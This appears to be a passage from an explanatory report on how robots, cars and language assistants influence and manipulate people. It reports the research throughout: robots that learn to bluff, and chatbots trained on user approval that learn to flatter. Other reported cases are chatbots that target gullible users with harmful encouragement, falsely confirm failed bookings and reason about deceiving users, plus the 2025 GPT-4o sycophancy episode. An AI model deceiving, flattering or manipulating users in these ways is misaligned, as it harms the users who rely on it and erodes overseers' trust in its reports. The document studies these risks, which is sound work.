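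A car can also warn pedestrians. In Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' method, it switches on a danger signal when its limit on collision risk starts to affect its plan. They simulated 1,000 pedestrians, of whom half were concerned about the danger, a quarter were unconcerned throughout, and a quarter were unaware until the car warned them. The signal reduced slowdowns by about 90% and full stops by about 70%. However, the researchers programmed the unaware pedestrians to respond to the signal, so the simulation estimates how useful an effective warning would be but doesn't test whether real people would heed one.

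A warning can also help the car tell whether a person is unaware or unconcerned, and it is a safer way to find out than nudging the car towards them. Suppose that someone who keeps walking is equally likely to be either, and that a warning stops 90% of unaware people but no unconcerned ones. If the person keeps walking after the warning, the chance that they are unconcerned rises from 50% to 91%.

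The signal is least useful for people who have seen the car and expect it to deal with any danger. They move like people who have not noticed it, so κ is 0 for both groups, but a warning gives those who have seen the car little new information. If the car stops for them every time, they may also learn that ignoring its warnings has no consequences.

For these people, the robot has to make room itself. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* tested this with a small wheeled robot that tracked a person's legs with a laser scanner. The robot correctly identified whether the person was concerned, and a measure of its deviation from the shortest path was 62% higher when the person was unconcerned. That detour is modest in an open room, but a narrow street may not have space for it.

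A robot can also reduce its dependence on predictions by making its intentions clear. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, multiply the penalty for each movement by a factor that grows over the planning period. If the factor grows by 10% per step, the penalty for a turn after 20 steps is 6.7 times the penalty for the same turn now, so the robot turns early and people can see which side it will pass on. A limit on how far the robot may depart from its ideal path keeps it from giving way indefinitely. The planner can violate its collision limits by incurring a penalty, so the method doesn't guarantee safety without a separate safety monitor.

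### Which safeguards catch which errors

| Human model | Typical error | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | Expects nobody to make room | Predictions that depend on the machine's plan | The machine trusts a response that never comes |
| Best response | Expects an inattentive person to yield | Worst-case monitor with a confidence check; danger signal | The surprise comes too late to brake |
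| Noisy-rational with fixed β | Stays confident after a failed prediction | Updating β | The person reliably does what the model rates as worse |
| Strategic person | Expects a different equilibrium from the one the person is playing | Allowance for deviations | The payoffs are wrong, or the allowance is too small |
| Partner | Treats a justified correction as a mistake | Shutdown commands that the machine always obeys | Nobody notices the problem in time |

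A confidence check is the most broadly useful of these safeguards, because engineers don't need to foresee why a prediction will fail. But it makes the machine more cautious whenever someone behaves unexpectedly, which rewards unexpected behaviour. In the worked example, after a driver refuses to yield once, the car waits the next time. Drivers who notice this have a reason to refuse again, and the car will model their strategy as noise. None of the experiments on confidence checks gave people repeated encounters with the same machine, so they could not detect this kind of learning.

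## When influencing people becomes manipulating them

A machine can exploit the way people learn, just as drivers exploit the way a car learns when they refuse to yield to make it more cautious. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied a robot that knows what both sides want, working with a person who has to infer the robot's goal from its actions. This reverses the assistance game, in which only the person knows the goal. They found that a planner can discover misleading behaviour without being told to mislead, if it has a reward to maximise and a good enough model of how people learn.

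### The robot that carries one plate

In their main example, a person and a robot set a table in two steps. At each step, either of them can carry up to two plates, but they cannot both carry at once. Both want plates on the table, and each would rather the other carried them. If N is the number of plates on the table at the end, the rewards are

$$R_R = N - \theta_r \sum_t (u_R^t)^2, \qquad R_H = N - \theta_h \sum_t (u_H^t)^2$$

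where u is the number of plates carried in a step and θ measures how much each side dislikes carrying. Here θ_r is 0.2 and θ_h is 0.25. The robot knows both numbers, but the person knows only θ_h.

A robot that acts as if the person also knew θ_r carries two plates at each step. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person, who carries nothing, earns 4.

Losey and Sadigh then had the robot model the person as *trusting*. A trusting person learns about θ_r from what the robot does, but assumes the robot is not trying to affect what they learn. Two plates in one step are worth 2 − 4θ_r to the robot and one plate is worth 1 − θ_r, so an honest robot carries only one if θ_r is above 1/3. When this robot brings one plate, the trusting person concludes a second would be too much for it. The person then carries two plates in the next step and the robot carries none. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 =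 2.8 and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4, the person has lost 2, and one fewer plate reaches the table.

Helping by carrying two plates is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the person, the same as waiting for the robot to bring one more. The result therefore depends on an assumption about which equilibrium the person and robot follow. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that real people and robots may not coordinate on the same one.

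A suspicious person would realise that the robot might be bluffing. Bluffing earns the robot 3 − θ_r and carrying everything earns it 4 − 8θ_r, so it gains by bluffing whenever θ_r is above 1/7. From a single plate, the person can therefore infer only that θ_r is between 1/7 and 1. Their next action depends on what they believed beforehand.

| Belief about θ_r beforehand | Person | Average estimate if the robot brings one plate | What the robot does | Rewards (robot, person) |
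|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values up to 1.5 equally likely | Trusting | 2/3 | Bluffs | 2.8, 2 |
| All values up to 1.5 equally likely | Suspicious | 4/7 | Bluffs | 2.8, 2 |
| Low values much likelier | Trusting | 0.43 | Bluffs | 2.8, 2 |
| Low values much likelier | Suspicious | Below 1/3 | Carries all four plates | 2.4, 4 |

Suspecting a bluff helps only someone who already has good reason to think the robot finds carrying easy. Someone who knows nothing about the robot still ends up carrying two plates, because the robot may well dislike carrying. People meeting a new kind of machine are usually more like the second person.

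### Misleading people who may benefit

Misleading someone does not always leave them worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, so the person concluded that the robot put little weight on reaching the goal and took over. This robot did better on both its own objective and the person's than two robots that did not reason about what the person would learn.

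One likely reason is that the person started with a badly wrong belief about how much the robot disliked effort. The robot's dislike averaged 5 and the person's averaged 1, but the person initially put the robot's at about 0.1. Pulling the table away moved that estimate in the right direction, and the side that minded pushing less did more of it. When the simulated people did not learn from the robot's actions, the tactic could leave the robot worse off than the simpler methods, because it had pulled the table backwards without changing their belief.

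Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always pushed to keep the pendulum upright. The other unbalanced it at the start of each trial so that the person would take over. Each person did five trials with each version. With the second version, people spent significantly more time controlling the pendulum (p < 0.001), but it stayed upright for less time (p < 0.05).

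People also felt they understood the two versions about equally well, with scores of 5.5 and 5.1 out of 7. But they were much less inclined to think the second version shared their goal of keeping the pendulum upright (3.5, against 5.6 for the first). Losey and Sadigh conclude that this version successfully misled them. That is only partly right, because the robot's reward also included getting the person involved, so people who suspected it of having a different goal had a point. The researchers also programmed the unbalancing directly, so the study shows that people respond to such a tactic. The evidence that a planner will find one on its own comes from the plate example and the simulation.

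Losey and Sadigh defend the approach as a way to stop robots from helping too much. A patient recovering the use of an arm needs to do the work, and a rehabilitation robot that does it for them slows their recovery. That is a reason for the robot to help less, but it isn't clear why the robot would also need to mislead the patient about its goal. A therapist can tell a patient, "I'm going to help less today so that you do more."

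### Learning to influence people from recordings

The plate robot had an explicit theory of how people learn. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a machine can learn to influence people without one. They used *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error with people. The recordings showed pairs of people playing Overcooked, the cooking game from earlier. The algorithm estimates a value Q for each action in each situation:

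$$Q(x^t, u_R^t) \approx r^t + \gamma\, Q(x^{t+1}, u_R^{t+1})$$

The next situation, x^{t+1}, already includes whatever the other player did, so the estimated values reflect people's reactions without a separate human model. The algorithm can also combine pieces of different games. If one player left a plate on a counter, and in another game a player picked up a nearby plate and served the soup, it can learn that leaving a plate near someone leads to served soup. The method lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the recordings, so that it doesn't rely on guesses about them.

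Hong and colleagues recorded 20 long games with the usual rules, and five in which one player got a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters without the other player knowing. Ten people then played with the trained agent and with agents trained in other ways. In one task, the team earned double points if the human delivered the soup, and in another, if the soup contained only tomatoes. Nobody told the human players about these bonuses. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the agent's teams averaged about 220 points in the first task, roughly 50% more than the next best method. In the second, they averaged about 165, roughly double the other teams' scores.

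In the delivery task, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had used this tactic.

A second version of the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from the last few moments of play. When tomato soups were worth double, it blocked the onions until its partner went for the tomatoes, then returned to its own work. To test whether such agents succeeded by influencing their partners, Hong and colleagues paired them with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage with real people came from influencing them. The rise in scores between the first and last 100 steps of each game is weaker evidence, since a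 team must cook a soup before serving it.

The first version of the agent had no model of its partner's goals or beliefs. A machine can therefore learn to influence people even with a purely stochastic model of them, provided the model links the machine's actions to what people do next.

Hong and colleagues' agent was helping its team, and a partner who knew about the bonus would presumably have wanted the tomatoes too. But Micah Carroll, a Berkeley computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Science News Explores that blocking someone's path is different outside a game. An AI that blocked people's access to places or information could be dangerous even if it was trying to help. Carroll added that people do not yet have a good way to specify which kinds of influence they accept, such as letting an AI argue for a strategy but not force it on them.

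### Four features of manipulation

Researchers disagree about where influence becomes manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that the possible definitions depend on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains how the first two apply to machines. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of planning how to affect some objective, even if it does not think as a person does. Covertness means people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harm means they end up worse off.

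Four machines from the research on robots and cars show how these features combine.

| Machine | Incentive and intent | Covert? | Harm to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that nudges into a lane to merge | Yes | Mostly not, since the driver can see what it wants | A short delay, or a crash if the driver does not react |
| Robot that turns a mug so that the better grip is also the easier one | Yes | Usually | None, if the robot is right about where the mug is going |
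| Drone that stays unpredictable to keep its influence | Yes | Yes, it keeps its goal unclear | More waiting, and less ability to predict the drone |
| Plate robot | Yes | Yes | Reward falls from 4 to 2 |

All four machines have an incentive to change what people do, and all four plan to do so. Incentive and intent separate planned influence from accidental side effects, but distinguishing the mug case from the plates case depends on covertness and harm.

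The merging car is the least covert example. If it wrongs the driver, it does so in a way closer to coercion than manipulation, because the driver yields to avoid a crash. But how covert a merge is can depend on its purpose. In Sadigh's experiments, one car merged in front of people because its reward penalised their speed. A driver would see the car changing lanes and have no reason to suspect that it was doing so to slow them down.

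A definition based on covertness alone has the opposite problem with the mug. It would count turning the mug as manipulation because most people would not notice why the robot did it, even though the robot did it for the person's comfort. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it. People who learned why the robot had turned the mug would probably take the easier grip anyway, but if they learned that the robot could easily carry two plates, they would leave the plates to the robot.

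The drone also fails this check. Its reward includes the person's uncertainty about its goal, so an honest explanation would remove what the drone is rewarded for creating. The drone is arguably a clearer case of manipulation than the plates, where the person's false belief is only a means to less carrying. Unpredictability doesn't have to be hidden, though. A railway can announce that it checks tickets at random without saying which trains it will check. A drone's designers could similarly tell people that it sometimes holds its course, although the method Sagheb and colleagues tested depends on uncertainty about the drone's goal as well as its next move.

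Covertness has had the most influence on recent definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and cites a study in which chatbots with hidden objectives did this without being told which tactics to use. But Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports the objection that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. For example, a person can openly sulk until a friend gives in, and explaining the tactic would not stop it from working. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accordingly treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

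Harm doesn't settle whether influence is manipulation either. The robot that pulled the table backwards left the simulated person better off, but a real person might still object to the trick. The plate robot's influence is both covert and harmful, and that combination is a reasonable warning sign in machines that act around people.

### Should machines plan their influence?

Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots will inevitably influence the people around them. A car that merges aggressively may make other drivers more defensive, and one that always yields may make them more aggressive. Designers who ignore these effects will still cause them, but without choosing them. Sagheb and colleagues therefore want planners to predict and control the robot's influence.

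Planned influence can also protect people. Hong and colleagues give the example of a car that detects a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked vehicle. If the car stops abruptly, aggressive drivers may try to pass it, but if it slows gradually, the drivers behind may slow down too. None of those drivers can see the pedestrian, and there is no time to explain. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News Explores that AI could help people reach their goals when they do not know the best way, but she also warned that recommendation systems can push people to buy more or watch more television.

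The main objection is that this kind of planning treats people as a means. The plate robot's planner tracks the person's belief about the robot just as it tracks the number of plates on the table, and it changes whichever raises its reward. Sagheb and colleagues similarly define a robot's policy as influential if it raises the robot's reward and the person behaves differently because of it. This definition applies whether or not the influence is covert or harmful, so it covers both the plate robot and the careful car. Building a planner to maximise influence in this sense does not make it favour either kind of behaviour.

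People also plan around one another's reactions, and nobody objects when a teacher chooses an example that will make a student curious. The distance between the machine's goal and the person's matters more than whether the machine plans around the person's reactions. Suppose the plate robot's reward also includes the person's reward, multiplied by a weight w. Carrying all the plates is then worth 2.4 + 4w, and bluffing is worth 2.8 + 2w. The robot bluffs if w is below 0.2 and carries the plates if it is higher. In this example, a fairly small weight on the person's reward is enough to make honesty the better plan.

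This protection depends on the robot being right about what is good for the person. Suppose a designer decides that carrying plates is healthy exercise and scores it as a benefit of 0.25u² instead of a burden of the same size. The designer's score for the person is then 4 whether or not the robot bluffs. The robot still gains 0.4 by bluffing, so it misleads the person however large w is. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent that does not understand people's values can steer them towards the wrong objective. They recommend giving such agents appropriate uncertainty about what people want, which would help here only if it included the possibility that the person dislikes carrying plates.

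The case for planning openly is therefore strongest when the machine and the person want nearly the same thing, or when the influence would still work if it were explained to the person. The objection applies most when the machine gains from the person's false belief. Predicting influence helps in both situations, because a designer cannot rule out a harmful effect that the planner does not represent. But a planner can predict people's responses without searching for ways to exploit them. Fisac and colleagues' short-range planner did something close to this by leaving out the influence term, and the honest plate robot does it by playing the equilibrium of a game in which both sides know each other's goals.

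### Is the moving-obstacle model free of influence?

A planner that models people as moving obstacles never bluffs, because it has neither an incentive nor an intent to influence them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss hiding incentives from a system by using a causal model in which its outputs do not affect people, and a moving-obstacle model has this property by default.

The machine still influences people, for example when drivers learn that a car always waits and become more aggressive. The model leaves out these effects, so the planner can neither exploit nor avoid them. By the four features, such a car causes harm without manipulating anyone.

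Engineers can also reintroduce an incentive to influence people through how they develop the machine. Suppose they test ten versions of a car, each with a different safety margin, and keep the one that completes its trips fastest. If other drivers make room for the versions that leave the smallest gaps, the engineers will select a car that pressures people, even though its planner predicts that nobody will react. They would notice only if they measured how other drivers behaved around each version.

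## Language assistants trained on users' reactions

Engineers who keep whichever version of a self-driving car finishes its trips fastest may end up with one that pressures other drivers. Training a language assistant selects in the same way, on a much larger scale. It tries out many replies, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users' reactions, training favours replies that produce the reactions that score well, even if nobody meant to build an assistant that influences people.

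### How approval becomes a model of the user

A typical assistant has no separate planner that predicts the user and then chooses a reply. It has a policy π, a neural network that gives the probability of each reply y to a conversation x. If developers reward thumbs-up ratings, training searches for the policy with the highest average approval:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x, y)\Big]$$

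The last factor is a human model that depends on the machine's action, like the chance that a driver yields given that the car merges. Training never has to calculate this factor. It samples replies, records the ratings, and adjusts the network to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely in similar conversations. The network ends up acting as if it could predict what a user will approve of, much as Hong and colleagues' cooking agent learned to steer its partners without an explicit model of them. Rewarding longer sessions or return visits instead of high ratings would favour different replies in the same way.

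The conversation x also contains clues about the user, such as what they have said about themselves and how they phrase a question, so the policy can learn to treat users differently. Developers want it to explain things at the right level for each user, but it can also learn which users will approve of a bad answer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users' approval does not reliably show whether a reply helped them. People like to hear that they are right, they rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they often cannot see what the assistant did. Developers still have reasons to use ratings, which are free to collect and can help tailor an assistant to each person.

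### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and another language model decided how those users would rate its replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

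| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
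| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely did any of this, though it gave some bad advice in the third setting and often agreed with users in the fourth. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Training had similar effects on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Some of the settings rest on stronger assumptions about people than others. In the third, users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The booking setting doesn't depend on unusual users. Until they try to travel, users can't see whether the booking tool worked, so even sensible people approve of a false confirmation.

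### Targeting a small minority

Most people who discuss a drug problem with a chatbot would presumably not reward it for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. "Gameable" users approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the gameable users were not described as gullible.

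A simple calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose harmful encouragement scores +1 with a gameable user and −1 with anyone else, and sound advice scores the opposite.

| Policy | Average score when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Harmful encouragement for gameable users only | 1 |

A chatbot that cannot tell users apart scores highest by giving everyone sound advice. One that can tell them apart scores 0.04 higher by targeting the gameable ones. If it recognises every gameable user, targeting still raises its score as long as it mistakes fewer than 1 in 49 of the others for gameable. Paid raters are harder to target than users because the chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will score its reply.

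Targeting is also easy to miss. In this example, average approval rises by only about 4%, which looks like an ordinary improvement. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find two harmful ones on average, but have a 13% chance of finding none.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a plan to deceive them for their own benefit. Some definitions of manipulation require intent, and this reasoning is relevant to whether the chatbot had it. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer. The incentive is easier to establish, since harmful replies raised the chatbot's reward.

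The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. That finding supports the basic mechanism with real people, but it doesn't show that models target vulnerable users. The study's own training also covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so the study does not show a chatbot learning to cultivate a user over weeks.

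### Safety training and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing these behaviours. The first was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into every round. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, yet it looked safer on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. Those tests use ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to trigger behaviour that depends on signs of a gullible user. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

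The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually notice a missing ticket, but they might never learn that the chatbot raised the weather because a tool was broken.

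In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge let through. A filter therefore has to do more than recognise bad replies, because training keeps pushing the chatbot towards replies that please the user and pass the filter.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

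GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, became noticeably more sycophantic soon after OpenAI began rewarding it more directly for users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model, which finished rolling out on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

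The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The company also used approval to decide whether to release the update. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new model, and it did well on most of the automated tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. A trial that measures approval is a poor way to catch a model that has learned to win approval, just as measuring trip times would not show that a car was pressuring other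 drivers.

OpenAI's account is better evidence than a simulation would be that the problem can reach real products. The cause is still uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The account also describes a general shift towards flattery and gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

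### Benchmarks for newer models

Several benchmarks now test whether models manipulate a user over a whole conversation. One of the broadest, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios involving emotional support, unclear rules, public controversies, shopping and life decisions. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, then scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics such as false urgency, invented facts and encouraging dependence.

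Four models averaged manipulation scores above 30 out of 150: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. According to a public ranking, they were among the five most capable models in the test. The other, GPT-5.4, ranked second in capability but had a significantly lower manipulation score. More capable models are therefore not always more manipulative, and Yue and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the result.

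These scores do not measure how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. Each model received a "hidden KPI" (a target to pursue without telling the user) and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge had instructions not to give zeros lightly and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it. After adjustment for each rater's habits, the judge's scores correlated only 0.46 with human raters' scores. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

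The benchmark's evidence of harm has a similar problem. Across models and scenario types, higher manipulation scores went with much lower user resistance, a correlation of −0.89. But part of that correlation was built into the test, because the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant exploited a weakness, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance.

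Yue and colleagues also changed the hidden aims of two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 used dependence and emotional blackmail more when told to push for a particular outcome, such as greater dependence, and less when told to respect the user's autonomy. Neither instruction made much difference to how well users resisted GPT-5.4. Companies that build products on someone else's model usually write such instructions themselves, so the developer may not learn from its own tests how the model behaves in those products.

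In all 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model defending a mistake after the user had pointed it out. But *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering, with more appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. This behaviour may not have appeared in the simulated conversations because simulated users tend to object less than people do.

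### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an assistant's hidden aim affects people's choices. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants. One tried to help, another secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics. Each person worked through three imaginary problems about either money or emotions. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. People rated the options before and after the conversation.

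| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotions | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, money | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
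| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotions | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful switches in the money problems, 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the helpful assistant. The difference is therefore either 33 or 27 percentage points, large in either case. The tactics did not increase harmful switches, although more people noticed something wrong in the money problems. Most people still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

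The choices had no real consequences, and the researchers gave the assistant its hidden aims. The experiment therefore measures how vulnerable people are to such an assistant, not how likely they are to encounter one. University of Bayreuth (2026) describes another experiment, on investment advice, in which biased recommendations turned some people away from the best option when they would have decided well on their own.

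Assistants can also change people's decisions without any hidden aim. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive. This bias would benefit a seller, but the experiment gives no evidence that the chatbot was aiming to increase sales, so the influence lacks the intent that many definitions of manipulation include.

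### Flattery and its effects

Flattery is a more ordinary kind of influence, and the evidence on it comes from larger experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it was by testing 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

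They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were with the flattering replies.

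| | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. The size of the harm is also uncertain because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism. They left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The experiments also cannot show whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

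*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further towards what they already wanted to do, and its result was more reassuring. In an experiment with 1,500 people in 30 decision settings, people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together, though the effect was weaker when the researchers made the advice more sycophantic. Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Flattering advice may be worse than candid advice but still contain enough information to improve on no advice.

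### Beliefs, behaviour and lasting effects

Most of this evidence concerns what people say immediately after a conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the main outcomes were ratings of how right people felt and what they intended to do. The measure closest to actual behaviour was a letter to the other person in the conflict. In it, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing such a letter for an experiment is much easier than apologising in person.

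Sabour and colleagues recorded choices, but the choices were hypothetical. People may think less carefully when they cannot lose money, which would exaggerate the effect. On the other hand, the conversations were short, and an assistant that someone has trusted for months could have more influence.

Evidence of lasting harm is weaker still. Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of a single interaction. Sabour and colleagues told participants afterwards what the assistants had been doing and which options were best. This debriefing protected participants but would have undone much of any lasting effect. Cheng and colleagues do cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. However, correcting a false belief with evidence is different from making someone dependent on praise, and the dependence may not last as long.

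The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws the similarly limited conclusion from the wider literature that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. It discusses deliberate manipulation as malicious use and threats to human autonomy as a separate, systemic risk. An assistant that learns to please users can threaten their autonomy even when no one is acting maliciously.

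### How users adapt

Users also learn about assistants, and what they learn affects how much influence an assistant has. They may come to rely on it more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received flattery trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The paper's title refers to dependence, but this result measures what people said they intended to do after one session. A test of dependence would have to track whether people returned more often and asked friends less.

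People may also check an assistant's answers less. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", which gives them little reason to look for a second opinion. In Sabour and colleagues' study, participants became somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option as they moved through the three emotional problems. The researchers suggest that initial wariness was fading, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and tiredness could also explain it.

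Experience can make people more sceptical instead. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* concludes that its results fit users who allow for the usual amount of flattery but cannot tell when there is more. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. The evidence supports $50, but one leans towards $20 and the other towards $80. An assistant that shifts its advice $10 towards each person's leaning recommends $40 and $60. If they know about the shift and correct for it, both invest $50. If an update doubles the shift to $20, the assistant recommends $30 and $70, and the same $10 correction leaves them at $40 and $60.

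Even after the update, they end up closer together than they began. But they would also have moved closer if they had followed the original advice without correction, so convergence alone does not prove that people discount flattery. They are like the suspicious person working with the plate-carrying robot, who knew that robots might bluff but not whether this one was.

General distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of flattery. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some people believed that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply as lower in quality, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

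Researchers disagree about whether users' preferences will make assistants more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because users like it and come back for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* finds that market forces are not pushing towards more sycophancy. OpenAI's experience fits both views. Users' approval in the trial encouraged the company to release the flattering model, and feedback after the release contributed to the company's decision to withdraw it.

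Users can also act strategically. Williams and colleagues' political chatbot inferred a user's opinion from the way they asked a question. Someone who understood this could reveal their opinion to get agreement, or hide it to get a more candid answer. A user who wants harmful replies can also rate them highly and so influence later training. If an assistant remembers its users, people might do this by accident, teaching it to behave badly only with them. These possibilities follow from how the systems work, but the simulated users did not learn, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would exploit them.

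### What carries over from robots and cars

The most important finding from robotics is that a machine can learn to influence people without an explicit theory of what they want or believe. This applies directly to language assistants. Testing with simulated people is also difficult in both fields, since a chatbot that behaves well with simulated users may later talk to someone whose weaknesses the simulation did not include.

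The finding that influence fades may carry over less well to language assistants, because people have little chance to learn to resist bad advice if they get no clear sign that it was bad. Sagheb and colleagues' drivers learned to get around the car that was slowing them down because they could see the delay at once. Someone who relied on a false booking confirmation will find out eventually, but someone who was wrongly told that they were right in a quarrel may never find out.

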